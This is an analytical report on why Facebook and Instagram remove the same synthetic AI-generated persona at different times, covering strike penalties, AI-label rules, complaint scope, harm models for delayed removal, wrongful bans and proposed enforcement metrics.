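If the difference between the platforms were half as large, the study would need about four times as many pairs. StopAntisemitism's totals include too few accounts to show which platform removes more. TikTok's removal rate was 16 points higher than Instagram's, but with 85 accounts the 95% interval runs from 5 points lower to 36 points higher.

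The pairs also have to come from different operators, because removals of linked accounts aren't independent. A study of 66 pairs therefore needs close to 66 operators, far more than the published cases include.

The researcher should list the pairs of accounts while both are still online, as the NATO centre did with its bots. Pairs collected from the news will make gaps between removals look more common than they are. i24NEWS had a story about Goldman's Facebook page because Instagram had removed him and Facebook hadn't. If both accounts had disappeared that Sunday night, there would have been no gap to report.

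## Finding out why enforcement differs within one company

Two accounts can come down weeks apart even when the same policy applies to both. Suppose Meta applied the same rules on Facebook and Instagram, every account faced the same constant daily risk of removal, and Meta handled a persona's two accounts separately. Half of all pairs would then come down more than one half-life apart. Purchased bots on Facebook have an estimated half-life of 49 days, so at that rate half of the pairs would come down more than seven weeks apart.

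A long gap between removals is therefore weak evidence of different treatment. The evidence is stronger if one app nearly always acts first, or if a complaint or other event involving only one of the accounts came just before the removal. Meta has seldom explained why its apps treat a persona differently, so outsiders mostly have to infer the reasons from its rules and the dates.

### Different penalties

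The best-documented difference is in how Meta punishes repeat offenders. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, a decision from June 2026, upheld Meta's permanent ban on an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Its owner had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. This was the Board's first case about a whole account instead of single posts, and Meta gave it details that the company's public pages leave out. Together, the decision and those pages give this sequence for an ordinary violation:

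1. Meta removes the post and tells the user which rule it broke.
2. Meta decides whether to add a strike, depending on the severity of the violation and its context.
3. A first strike normally brings a warning. For most minor violations, the user can erase it by completing a short course.
4. Further strikes bring restrictions, which depend on the app.
5. Each strike expires after a year.
6. Meta disables an account that reaches a set number of standard strikes, or a separate number of severe ones.

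Meta can also skip the sequence, either for false identity or after one very serious violation, such as a credible threat of violence.

According to Meta's *Counting strikes* (2025), Meta gives no strike for most violations if the post is more than 90 days old, or for severe violations if it is more than four years old. If Meta removes several posts at once without a separate notice for each, it may count them as a single strike. Both rules favour personas that Meta finds late. A persona that had posted offending videos for eight months could have one strike after its first review.

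Facebook and Instagram differ at the fourth step. On Facebook, Meta stops an account from posting for a day at the seventh strike and for longer at later ones, up to thirty days at a time. Meta told the Oversight Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for violations. It only stops them from broadcasting live, for longer periods as their records worsen. The Board doubted that this is much of a deterrent, since only users with more than 1,000 followers can go live and many of them never do. It also found that Meta doesn't publish the full list of restrictions it can apply to an Instagram account before disabling it.

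Meta had restricted the banned account ten times, seven of them for thirty days, but its owner could still post throughout. On Facebook, seven thirty-day restrictions would have kept him from posting for 210 days.

Meta doesn't publish the number of strikes that ends an account, but Instagram's former head of safety, Vaishnavi Jayakumar, testified that Instagram suspended accounts for prostitution and sexual solicitation only at the 17th violation, according to The Post Millennial, a conservative news site. The Board's case seems to fit that figure. On Facebook's schedule, strikes seven to sixteen bring ten bans on posting, the last seven of which are for thirty days. If Instagram times its live bans in the same way, the account had 16 strikes, which would match Meta's statement to the Board that the account was close to the threshold but hadn't crossed it. This is only a guess, because the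 Board doesn't give the length of the other three restrictions, and Meta may use different thresholds for different violations.

Taking 17 as the threshold, one can work out how far the penalties alone would separate a persona's two accounts. Suppose an invented persona earns one strike for every five days on which it can post, on both apps:

| Strike | Day on Instagram | Day on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
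| 7th | 35 | 35 |
| 10th | 50 | 61 |
| 13th | 65 | 166 |
| 17th (account disabled) | 85 | 306 |

Meta would remove the Instagram account 221 days before the Facebook one, even though it had judged every post identically. But posting bans would take up 221 of the Facebook account's 306 days, so it could post on only 85 days, the same number as the Instagram account. A study that compared only the two lifetimes would make Facebook look far more lenient.

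If this caused a gap, the Facebook account would stop posting for one, three, seven and then thirty days while the Instagram account kept posting, and Instagram would remove the persona first. Instagram did act first in both documented pairs, Emily Hart and Rabbi Goldman, but there are no reports of such pauses on their Facebook accounts. Hart's Instagram profile had also been online for less than two months when Instagram removed it for fraudulent activity, which needn't involve strikes.

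Goldman's Facebook presence was a Page, which further complicates his case. Meta generally applies the timed bans to personal accounts and to only some Pages that represent an individual, such as a celebrity or politician. Other Pages that keep breaking the rules may lose recommendations, reach or income, and Meta may eventually remove them. An operator's Page and the personal account that manages it can also each get strikes for the same post, whereas an Instagram persona is usually a single account.

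Meta's *How We’re Improving Facebook’s Penalty System* (2023) reports that nearly 80% of users with few strikes don't break the rules again within 60 days. Meta therefore keeps Facebook's heavier penalties for the seventh strike onward, when an account is more likely to belong to a determined offender. The same reasoning would apply to Instagram, and the Board gives no explanation from Meta for leaving Instagram out. The Board thinks a company whose penalties vary between its platforms should explain the differences to users, but it offered this as a principle and not a formal recommendation because the case was a pilot.

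### Different rules, or one rule on different dates

Instagram introduced a label for "AI creators" in May 2026. It said at the time that the label would not affect how widely it recommended an account's posts, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. On 31 August it renamed the label "AI-generated profile" and began excluding unlabeled profiles that feature an AI-made person from Explore, Reels and other recommendations.

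The rule concerns the person shown, so a human creator who makes pictures with AI doesn't need the label. Owners can recover their reach by adding the label or winning an appeal. Instagram says it made the rule because users dislike finding out late that a seemingly human profile features an AI-made person, according to TechSpot's *Instagram is making it harder for AI-generated personas to pass themselves off* (2026).

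Facebook introduced its equivalent, the "AI-generated Page" tag, on 2 December. It limits the reach of Pages that regularly show an AI-made person without the tag, according to *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026). The same day, both apps extended the penalty to single posts. If Meta detects a realistic AI-made image, video or recording that the uploader hasn't labeled, it stops recommending the post and notifies the uploader. An account that repeatedly fails to label such posts can lose recommendations for everything it publishes. Cartoons and minor edits are exempt.

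Lacsina (2026) explains in *Posting AI images on Facebook or Instagram?* that the penalty applies only to recommendations, so a persona with a million followers can still reach them.

It is less clear whether the December rules apply to Threads. Meta puts its "AI info" label on individual posts there, as it does on Facebook and Instagram, but press coverage of the rules names only those two apps.

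For 93 days, an unlabeled persona could lose its recommendations on Instagram and keep them on Facebook. A researcher tracking the same persona on both platforms would have found both accounts online, with the Instagram account gaining followers more slowly from some point in the autumn. The slowdown might not have a clear start date, because Instagram planned to phase in its detection over several weeks, according to TechRepublic. If the label rule was responsible, the two growth rates should move closer together after 2 December. Anyone who has saved weekly follower counts since the summer can check whether they do.

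The size of the effect depends on how many personas Meta recognises. Sunnetci (2026), in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*, reports that Instagram concedes automated detection can't identify every AI-made post. TechSpot notes that people can remove the technical markers Meta looks for, so the system then relies on operators' honesty. False positives are also likely. Instagram warns that its systems won't always be right, and Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects that stronger enforcement could bring more false positives. If the two apps' systems miss different personas, a gap in reach could continue even though the rules now match.

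Instagram removed Hart and Goldman in February and March 2026, months before the label rule existed, so the rule can't explain why Instagram removed them first.

It does, however, fit a wider pattern in which Meta sometimes introduces a rule on one app and extends it to the others later. In August 2024 Meta let Facebook users erase a first strike by taking a course, and in December it announced that its other platforms would follow, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. In between, a user could clear a first strike on Facebook, while one on Instagram could stay on record for a year. Anyone who finds a difference in enforcement should therefore check when each relevant rule reached each app before looking for another explanation.

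Facebook requires everyday names on personal accounts, a lasting difference from Instagram's rules, so a persona honestly labeled as AI-generated could be acceptable on Instagram but removable on Facebook. If this rule caused many of the gaps in removal times, Facebook would usually remove the persona first, which it did not do in the two known pairs.

### A complaint about one account

Sometimes Meta may not have looked at the persona's other account. When users report an account, the company's reviewers assess its profile picture, name, strike history and a limited number of recent posts, according to the Oversight Board. That list doesn't include accounts under the same name on Meta's other apps. Investigators who trace a network look for those accounts too, which is why most of the networks in Meta's August 2026 report lost accounts on both Facebook and Instagram.

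In the Board's case, Meta dealt with the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. When they first passed on her complaint, Meta removed one post that made sexual allegations about her and gave the account a strike, but it missed the two bullseye posts. After a second complaint, Meta found those posts and disabled the account. It also disabled other accounts linked to the same user, including two that had posted about the journalist.

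So Meta can extend a removal to an offender's other accounts when its internal experts take up a case. The Board doesn't say which apps the linked accounts were on, so it's unclear whether Meta did this across apps.

Child safety enforcement provides clearer evidence of removals across apps. Meta said in 2025 that it had removed nearly 135,000 Instagram accounts that year, along with 500,000 linked accounts on Facebook and Instagram, according to TechIssuesToday. That is almost four linked accounts for each original one. Investigators could not have traced 500,000 accounts by hand, so Meta evidently can find an offender's other accounts in bulk.

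We can only infer why Meta might not do this for every persona. A mistaken link can make an innocent person lose all their accounts at once, and Meta may accept that risk to protect children but not to remove a fake nurse. When Meta published its child safety figures, TechIssuesToday was reporting on a wave of bans that had wrongly suspended thousands of users.

If a gap arises because somebody complained about only one account, that account should disappear and its twin should stay up until somebody complains about it too. Hart's Facebook account stayed up until WIRED exposed the scheme, and the campaign group that reported on Goldman had named only his Instagram account. Both cases fit this explanation, though nobody outside Meta knows why it removed Hart's Instagram profile.

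A researcher could test this directly by collecting pairs of live accounts and reporting one account from each, chosen by coin toss. The other account would stay unreported for two weeks. There are three likely results:

- If the unreported accounts soon disappear along with the reported ones, Meta looks for twins, and the explanation is wrong.
- If only the reported accounts disappear, on whichever app, the complaint's narrow scope is enough to produce a gap.
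- If Instagram accounts disappear after a report and Facebook accounts don't, the two apps handle the same complaint differently.

After the two weeks, the researcher would report each surviving twin to Meta with proof that the same operator ran both accounts. If Meta still left the twin up, it would be doing so despite knowing about the connection between the accounts.

### The turn toward severe violations

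On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that its automated systems would focus on illegal and high-severity violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. For less severe violations, it would generally act only after somebody reported the content. Meta said its systems had been making too many mistakes and removing too much harmless material. Meta had been moving in this direction for some time. A month earlier, The Washington Times had reported an internal finding that the company over-policed content.

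The change covered both apps, so it could have kept some personas online longer without causing their accounts to be removed at different times. The same is true of Meta's earlier switch from removing AI-made misinformation to labeling it. Čejková dates that switch to July 2024 in *Meta's Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation*, using old versions of Meta's rules.

Meta's January 2025 policy change may still have widened the gaps indirectly. If Meta waits for reports, a persona's two accounts will come down at different times whenever one set of followers complains sooner than the other. The effect should be strongest for personas that only post political opinions under a false name, because Meta's systems still look for scams. Gaps should therefore have become more common among political personas since the change, with less difference among those that run scams.

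Both documented pairs date from 2026, so there are no earlier pairs to compare them with. The broader evidence on fake accounts doesn't suggest that Meta gave up on removing them. Both apps removed a larger share of the NATO centre's purchased bots in late 2025 than in 2024. Meta's removals of fake Facebook accounts fell in early 2025 but had partly recovered by the end of that year.

Meta presents the change as a success, saying in 2025 that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the US by more than 75%, according to The Post Millennial. That figure appears to measure the number of mistakes rather than the error rate. If so, Meta could have reached it just by removing fewer posts. For example, if it used to remove 100,000 posts a week and 10% of those removals were wrong, it would have made 10,000 mistakes a week. Cutting removals to 25,000 a week at the same error rate would reduce mistakes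 to 2,500, a fall of 75% with no gain in accuracy. Many posts that broke the rules would then stay up, including some from personas.

Meta's newer push toward automated moderation may matter more. Meta staff told The Guardian in November that the push had been a "mess", according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*. Meta disputes this and says its AI has been helpful. The new systems could create further differences in enforcement if they reach one app before another, but the staff complaints, as Harrison Dupré describes them, don't separate Facebook from Instagram.

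### Sign-up checks and audiences

The NATO centre's sign-up tests showed that Facebook also screens new accounts more strictly than Instagram. The fakes that get through on Facebook should therefore be harder to detect, and last longer, than those on Instagram.

This affects comparisons of all fake accounts more than comparisons of one persona's accounts on two platforms, because the same operator makes both accounts in a pair. But it also determines which pairs exist. Operators who fail Facebook's checks have no Facebook account to compare, so a study of pairs leaves out the personas that Facebook handled best, which would make Facebook look worse than it is.

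Some evidence suggests that Facebook also catches more than Instagram once accounts are running. Between 12 January and 10 April 2025, Meta counted over 7.1 million Facebook users and over 730,000 Instagram users who had committed a first minor violation and were eligible for the strike-erasing course, according to Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education*. The Facebook count is almost ten times the Instagram count, but Facebook's audience is far less than ten times as large. Meta may look harder for minor violations on Facebook, or Facebook users may write more posts that break a rule, and the totals don't distinguish between these explanations. If detection is stricter on Facebook, Facebook would usually act first.

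Audience size could easily reverse that order. Goldman had about eight times as many followers on Instagram as on Facebook, so if followers on both apps were equally likely to complain, his Instagram account would have drawn about eight times as many complaints. If Meta waits for 50 complaints before acting, in line with what platforms told the NATO centre's researchers, and the Facebook page draws one a day, the Instagram account would reach 50 within a week and the Facebook page after seven weeks, even with identical rules and equally careful reviewers.

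Journalists and campaign groups also notice large accounts first, so the effect of audience size would be hard to separate from the effect of a complaint that names one account. Personas with a larger audience on Facebook could show whether the cause is audience size or a difference between the apps. If it is audience size, Facebook should be the first app to remove them. Meta hasn't commented on this explanation, and Hart's case can't be used to test it because no Facebook follower count has been published.

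### Which causes have the best evidence

The table ranks possible causes of one account coming down before the other by how well they meet two requirements. The apps, or Meta's treatment of the two accounts, must have differed in the way the explanation requires, and that difference must fit what happened to actual personas.

| Rank | Cause | Evidence of a difference | Fit with Hart and Goldman | Meta's explanation |
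|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A complaint about one account | Reviewers of user reports don't appear to check other apps | Good, though what prompted Hart's first removal is unknown | None |
| 2 | Audience size | Clear for Goldman, unknown for Hart | Good for Goldman | None |
| 3 | Penalties | Meta confirmed it to the Board | Right order, but no sign that strikes played a part | Covers Facebook's schedule only |
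| 4 | Detection and sign-up checks | Tests with bots, and numbers of first violations | Poor, since it predicts that Facebook acts first | None |
| 5 | Label rules | Certain from 31 August to 2 December 2026 | None, since the rules came later and don't remove accounts | Users want to know who is real |
| 6 | The January 2025 change | None, since it covered both apps | Impossible to judge without earlier pairs | Too many mistakes |

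Penalties rank third among the explanations, even though Meta has confirmed that they differ between its platforms. Nobody has shown that accumulated strikes ended a synthetic persona's account, and Meta can remove an account for false identity without any strikes. Penalties would rank higher if researchers found that Facebook personas stopped posting for exactly thirty days at a time.

The first place in this ranking is also uncertain, because it depends on two cases that journalists reported partly because the accounts had different outcomes. A dozen pairs of accounts with known dates for every complaint could change the order. The label rule already ranks first for differences in reach during autumn 2026, because its dates are known and it directly affects recommendations.

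## Turning delay into harm and setting a target

If a persona's Facebook account outlasts its Instagram account by seven weeks, the extra time matters only if people see the persona during those weeks. Platforms should be trying to reduce the number of people a persona deceives, although removal times are easy to compare. Researchers understand fairly well how removal time relates to the number of people deceived by a single post, but they understand this much less well for accounts.

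### What late removal does to a post

Nobody can ethically leave illegal posts online to see how far they spread, so researchers simulate the spread. Truong and colleagues used a model called SimSoM, in which simulated users post messages, read what the accounts they follow have shared, and reshare some of it. Their network had 10,006 users and about 1.8 million follower links, drawn from Twitter data, and one message in a hundred was illegal. At every step, each illegal message ran the same risk of removal, which depended on the average delay τ:

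risk of removal per step = 1 − e^(−1/τ)

They tried average delays from two hours to 739 days and compared each with a network in which nobody removed anything. Delays under nine hours cut illegal content by 95% to 100%. A delay of about a day cut both the number of users who saw any illegal content and the number of times they saw it by only about 60%. Removal had a negligible effect once the delay passed a couple of weeks, and none beyond 46 days.

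Truong and colleagues estimated that the average delay for real posts was 31 days on Facebook and 87 on Instagram. Both delays are so long that, if the model is right, Facebook's eight-week lead spared its users almost no harm. The model also assumes that illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones. If they are more appealing, delay does more harm than it does in the simulation.

Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, had earlier treated harmful posts rather like infections. In their model, a post directly provokes n* further harmful posts if it stays up, and a smaller number, n_Δ, if the platform removes it after a delay Δ. Once replies to replies are included, removal prevents this share of the harm:

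harm prevented = (n* − n_Δ) / (1 − n_Δ)

They fitted the model to tweets from the second half of 2022. In a typical discussion under the hashtag #climatescam, n* was 0.75, and half of the direct responses came within seven and a half minutes. After 24 hours, a post would have provoked 0.648 of its 0.75 responses. Removing it at that point prevents (0.75 − 0.648) / (1 − 0.648), or 29%, of the harm. For #americafirst, where posts provoked fewer responses, the figure was 13%.

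Removal still prevents 29% when 86% of the direct responses have appeared, because each response it prevents would have provoked others. This effect is largest for the posts that spread best, so late removal is less futile for them than for ordinary posts.

The two models differ on the effect of a one-day delay, partly because the delay is defined differently in each. In Truong and colleagues' simulation, one day is the average, so half of the messages are gone within about 17 hours and some within minutes. Schneider and Rizoiu leave every post up for the full 24 hours. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) uses another model to show how much the first hours matter. In that model, stopping a topic on Twitter after 30 minutes cut the total number of posts about it by 93.8%, compared with 55.6% after four hours.

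Real removals fit this pattern. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, studied more than two million Facebook posts from the US news ecosystem and found that 90% of engagement came within 30 hours. Facebook's removals normally prevented 21% of the engagement the posts would otherwise have had. Nearly a week after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook began removing older posts, which prevented less than 1%.

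Posts also age at different speeds on different apps. Schneider and Rizoiu quote estimates that a post has a half-life of 105 minutes on Facebook and 20 hours on Instagram. If Meta removed the same picture from both apps after a day, the Facebook copy would already have reached most of its audience, and the Instagram copy a little over half. The same delay can therefore cause different amounts of harm on the two apps.

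### Why accounts are different

Removing a month-old post saves little because few people were going to see it again. A persona, however, will post again tomorrow, probably to more followers than today. The harm it does is roughly the sum of its daily views until removal:

exposure = v₁ + v₂ + … + v_T

Here v₁ is the number of views on the first day and T is the day of removal. If the audience grows steadily, daily views rise in proportion to the account's age, and total exposure rises with the square of its lifetime. Removing such a persona in half the time it would otherwise take prevents about three quarters of its exposure. The finding that removal is pointless after a couple of weeks is about posts and shouldn't be applied to personas.

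When a persona's audience grows steadily, its last days online also bring the most exposure. Jessica Foster, the invented soldier, stayed online for six days after Indicator's article, about 5% of her total time online. If her audience grew steadily throughout, those days brought about 10% of her exposure.

Two personas can have equal lifetimes and very different exposure. Suppose that Clara, the invented nurse, and Ines, another invented persona, each post once a day, and half of their followers see each post:

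| | Clara | Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 90 days | 90 days |
| Growth | 200 followers a day from the start | None for 80 days, then 1,800 a day |
| Followers at removal | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Views before removal | 409,500 | 49,500 |

Clara had more than eight times as many views as Ines, although they stayed online equally long and ended with the same number of followers. A researcher would need follower counts taken at regular intervals, or the platform's own view counts, to detect this difference.

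A platform that takes longer to remove a persona can also do less harm. Suppose platform A removes a persona after 20 days but recommends its posts until then, so it gets 5,000 views a day, or 100,000 in total. Platform B takes 60 days but stops recommending the persona after day 5, and views fall from 5,000 a day to 200. The total on B is 25,000 + 11,000, or 36,000. B took three times as long to remove the persona, but the persona got about a third as many views there. Instagram's penalty for unlabeled AI-made people could have this effect if Instagram recognises them before they gain many followers, because followers continue to see their posts.

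Views are an imperfect measure of harm. Judging by his sales page, Rabbi Goldman sold about one guide for every 300 Instagram followers, and a swindler who talks privately to fifty people might take more money than he did. Exposure is most useful for comparing personas of the same kind.

The benefit of removing an account is also smaller than its record suggests, because other accounts partly take its place. Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *If It Looks Like a User*, using a version of SimSoM that they fitted to about 820,000 Italian tweets and retweets about Covid vaccines. In each of 30 simulated networks of 50,000 users, they banned the five accounts that a ranking method picked as the worst spreaders of unreliable news.

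Researchers usually estimate a ban's effect by deleting the banned accounts' later posts from a finished record. By that estimate, the best method lowered the share of low-quality content by 7.5 percentage points. When Verdolotti and colleagues banned the same accounts while the simulation was running, the share fell by only 5.9 points, because the remaining users reshared other low-quality posts instead. The drop was about a fifth smaller than the usual estimate for the best method, and 12% smaller for the second-best.

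An account's influence may also fade by itself. In the real Italian data, the top five spreaders accounted for about 65% of low-quality reshares one day after a chosen date and about 40% after 120 days. Steady growth is therefore a reasonable assumption for a young persona but doubtful for an old one.

### Wrongful bans

Removing accounts sooner usually means deciding on less evidence. A two-day-old persona has a profile photo, a short biography and perhaps two posts, and so does a real person's new account.

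*Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes some of the mistakes, drawing on New York Times reporting. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. In March Meta flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception, and rejected her appeal a week later. Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. She sent identity documents and messaged Meta staff without success until the Times intervened. Press enquiries seem to speed up corrections as well as removals.

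More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. Meta replies that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also says its older tools had banned the five accounts the Times raised. Applied to a system that gets one removal in ten wrong, those percentages would still leave about one in twelve wrong.

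The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments on its case about account bans. Many people wrote that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others said they couldn't appeal or suspected that no human had reviewed their appeal. People with a grievance are the most likely to comment, so the comments can't show how common wrongful bans are. Some commenters had opened new accounts after a ban, and Meta disabled those too for ban evasion. These people would look like repeat offenders in a count of returning operators.

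Meta publishes error rates for posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put its precision, the share of removals that were correct, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports more than 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day in total. Meta also describes these mistakes as less than 0.1% of everything people posted, which is true but looks much better because it is a share of all posts, not of removals.

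Meta's later figures show Instagram catching up with Facebook by mid-2026. These averages can hide problems such as a bug in late 2025 that, according to Meta, more than doubled the number of false positives for a short time. The figures cover posts, and Meta gives no equivalent for accounts.

### Rare fakes and many real users

Even a very accurate detector can remove mostly real people if the accounts it looks for are rare. Let r be the share of accounts that are fake, s the share of fakes the detector catches and f the share of real accounts it flags by mistake. Then:

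precision = r·s / (r·s + (1 − r)·f)

This example again assumes two billion users, 5% of them fake, as Meta estimates for Facebook, and a detector that catches 90% of fakes. Nobody knows how many accounts are synthetic personas, so the lower rows of the table assume one in 10,000.

| What the detector looks for | Real users flagged by mistake | Fakes caught | Real users removed | Share of removals that are wrong |
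|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fakes (5%) | 1 in 100 | 90 million | 19 million | 17% |
| All fakes (5%) | 1 in 1,000 | 90 million | 1.9 million | 2% |
| Personas (0.01%) | 1 in 100 | 180,000 | 20 million | 99% |
| Personas (0.01%) | 1 in 1,000 | 180,000 | 2 million | 92% |
| Personas (0.01%) | 1 in 10,000 | 180,000 | 200,000 | 53% |

For only one removal in ten to be wrong, the persona detector could wrongly flag no more than about one real user in 100,000. A platform that removed personas automatically on their first day would struggle to be that accurate, because it would have so little evidence about each account.

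Truong and colleagues suggest that platforms immediately remove only obviously illegal material, and limit the circulation of doubtful material while they review it. The same approach would suit personas. If a platform stopped recommending 200,000 real users for three days, most would lose very little, but some could lose their livelihoods if it deleted their accounts. Pausing recommendations would also stop most of a young persona's growth during the review.

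Waiting does harm, though. In the Board's case, slow review left a journalist exposed to threats for a long time. The Board added that quicker action would have given the man who threatened her more chances to change his behavior.

### How a single target can mislead

Lawmakers have tried simple deadlines. Truong and colleagues recount that Germany and Austria required platforms to remove obviously illegal content within 24 hours, and that France's Constitutional Council struck down a similar law over concerns about free expression. The EU's Digital Services Act asks platforms to act "expeditiously" but sets no deadline in hours.

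Suppose a regulator instead required a median lifetime of under two days for fake accounts. In one month, a platform removes 950 crude bots within an hour each and 50 personas after 200 days each. The median lifetime and the slowest-tenth lifetime (the age by which 90% of the accounts are gone) are both at most an hour, because personas make up only 5% of the total. The platform could meet the target without removing personas any faster.

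Measuring from detection makes removal look even faster, since Clara was online for 90 days but would count as removed in one. A platform could then improve its score by waiting to classify an account as fake until it was ready to remove it, and searching less for personas would not hurt its score.

A measure that ignores returning operators rewards a platform for removing the same operator again and again. Suppose each of an operator's accounts lasts ten days and the operator opens another a day after each removal. After ten accounts, the operator has been online for 100 of 109 days, but the platform reports a median lifetime of ten days. A rival that takes 30 days but keeps the operator out for good would report a median three times as long. Some of the faster platform's advantage is real, because returning operators have to rebuild their audience, as Goldman's operator did after losing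 about 98% of his Instagram following.

Wrongful bans can also improve a platform's speed score. When a platform mistakes real newcomers for fakes and removes them on their first day, the median lifetime of its removed accounts falls. Removing old accounts can worsen the score if lifetime is measured from account creation. The dormant accounts from Pakistan that Meta found would then have raised its average lifetime, although hardly anyone had seen them.

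The number of accounts removed is no better a measure of harm prevented than the speed of removal. When Verdolotti and colleagues chose five accounts to ban by counting their low-quality reposts, the ban lowered the share of low-quality content by only half a percentage point, about a twelfth of the reduction from banning five better-chosen accounts.

### A set of measures

No single measure avoids all of these problems, but five measures together would be hard to satisfy without removing personas promptly. A company should publish each measure for each platform it owns, with personas counted separately from bulk bots.

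| Measure | How to calculate it | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Median and slowest-tenth lifetime | From the first post as the persona to removal, with accounts still online kept in the survival curve | Starting the clock late, or leaving out the hardest cases |
| Share removed before 1,000 followers | Among personas that either reached 1,000 followers or lost their account first, the share in the second group | Quick removals of accounts nobody saw, and slow ones of popular accounts |
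| Response time | From the first outside notice to a decision on the account, separately for user reports and press enquiries | Fast answers to journalists and slow ones to everybody else |
| Returns | Share of removed operators who are back within 90 days, and the followers they regain | Removing the same operator repeatedly |
| Wrongful removals | Share of a random sample of removals that independent reviewers would reverse, and the number per million real users | Buying speed with mistakes |

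The follower threshold deserves the most weight, because it is the closest of the five to harm. It also allows less time for personas that grow faster. Going by what her creator has said, Instagram would have had about three weeks to find Emily Hart before she reached the threshold, and removing her then would have prevented most of her following. Goldman was gaining about 44,000 followers a day in March, a rate that would bring a new account to 1,000 in about half an hour. No fixed number of days suits both personas. For an account growing as fast as Goldman's, the platform would have to hold back recommendations until someone had checked it.

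Meta says it disrupted the Iranian network that used the political scientist persona before the network "had time to build an authentic audience", but it doesn't say how large an audience would have been too late. A threshold of 1,000 followers would make such claims checkable. Accounts also become visible to researchers in Meta's Content Library at that size, so outsiders could at least look for personas that Meta had missed.

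Response time should be measured up to the platform's decision on the account, whereas Meta's EU figures stop at the first action of any kind. Reports that the platform never answers should stay in the calculation as unanswered. Otherwise a platform could improve its median by ignoring difficult reports.

Returns are the hardest to count because a platform can count only the operators it recognises. A rise in the count may mean that more operators are coming back or that investigators are getting better at spotting them. The count should also leave out people who were banned by mistake. Companies can track returns when they want to. Meta reports that it removed about 9,000 accounts and other assets of one terrorist organisation that was trying to re-establish itself.

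Reviewing a random sample of removals is a better way to measure wrongful removals than counting successful appeals. If software rejects most appeals, the count of successful appeals falls even though the platform makes just as many mistakes. The rate of wrongful removals matters as well as the total, because removing less also cuts mistakes, as Social Media Today points out. The Board has asked for detailed transparency reports on account bans, which would be the obvious place to publish both figures.

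An invented comparison shows why the measures belong together:

| Measure | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Median lifetime | 12 days | 25 days |
| Slowest-tenth lifetime | 240 days | 70 days |
| Removed before 1,000 followers | 55% | 80% |
| Median response to a user report | 1 day | 4 days |
| Operators back within 90 days | 60% | 30% |
| Wrongful removals | 12% | 5% |

Platform A has better medians and could truthfully advertise itself as twice as fast, but Platform B is better for users in almost every other respect. Platform B should still answer reports sooner.

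Numerical targets would be premature, because no company has published a baseline for any of these measures on personas. A sensible start would be to require a year of figures, then ask that a higher share of removals happen before an account reaches 1,000 followers, with no rise in wrongful removals. The condition on wrongful removals is essential because companies could otherwise meet the target most easily by banning more new accounts.

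All the measures except wrongful removals also depend on how many personas the platform has missed. An independent search can give a rough estimate. Suppose a platform identifies 80 personas in a month, outside researchers separately find 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The platform found 20 of the researchers' 50, or 40%, so its 80 are probably about 40% of a total near 200. This assumes that the two searches are independent, but popular personas are easier for everyone to find, so the true total is probably higher and the platform's share lower.
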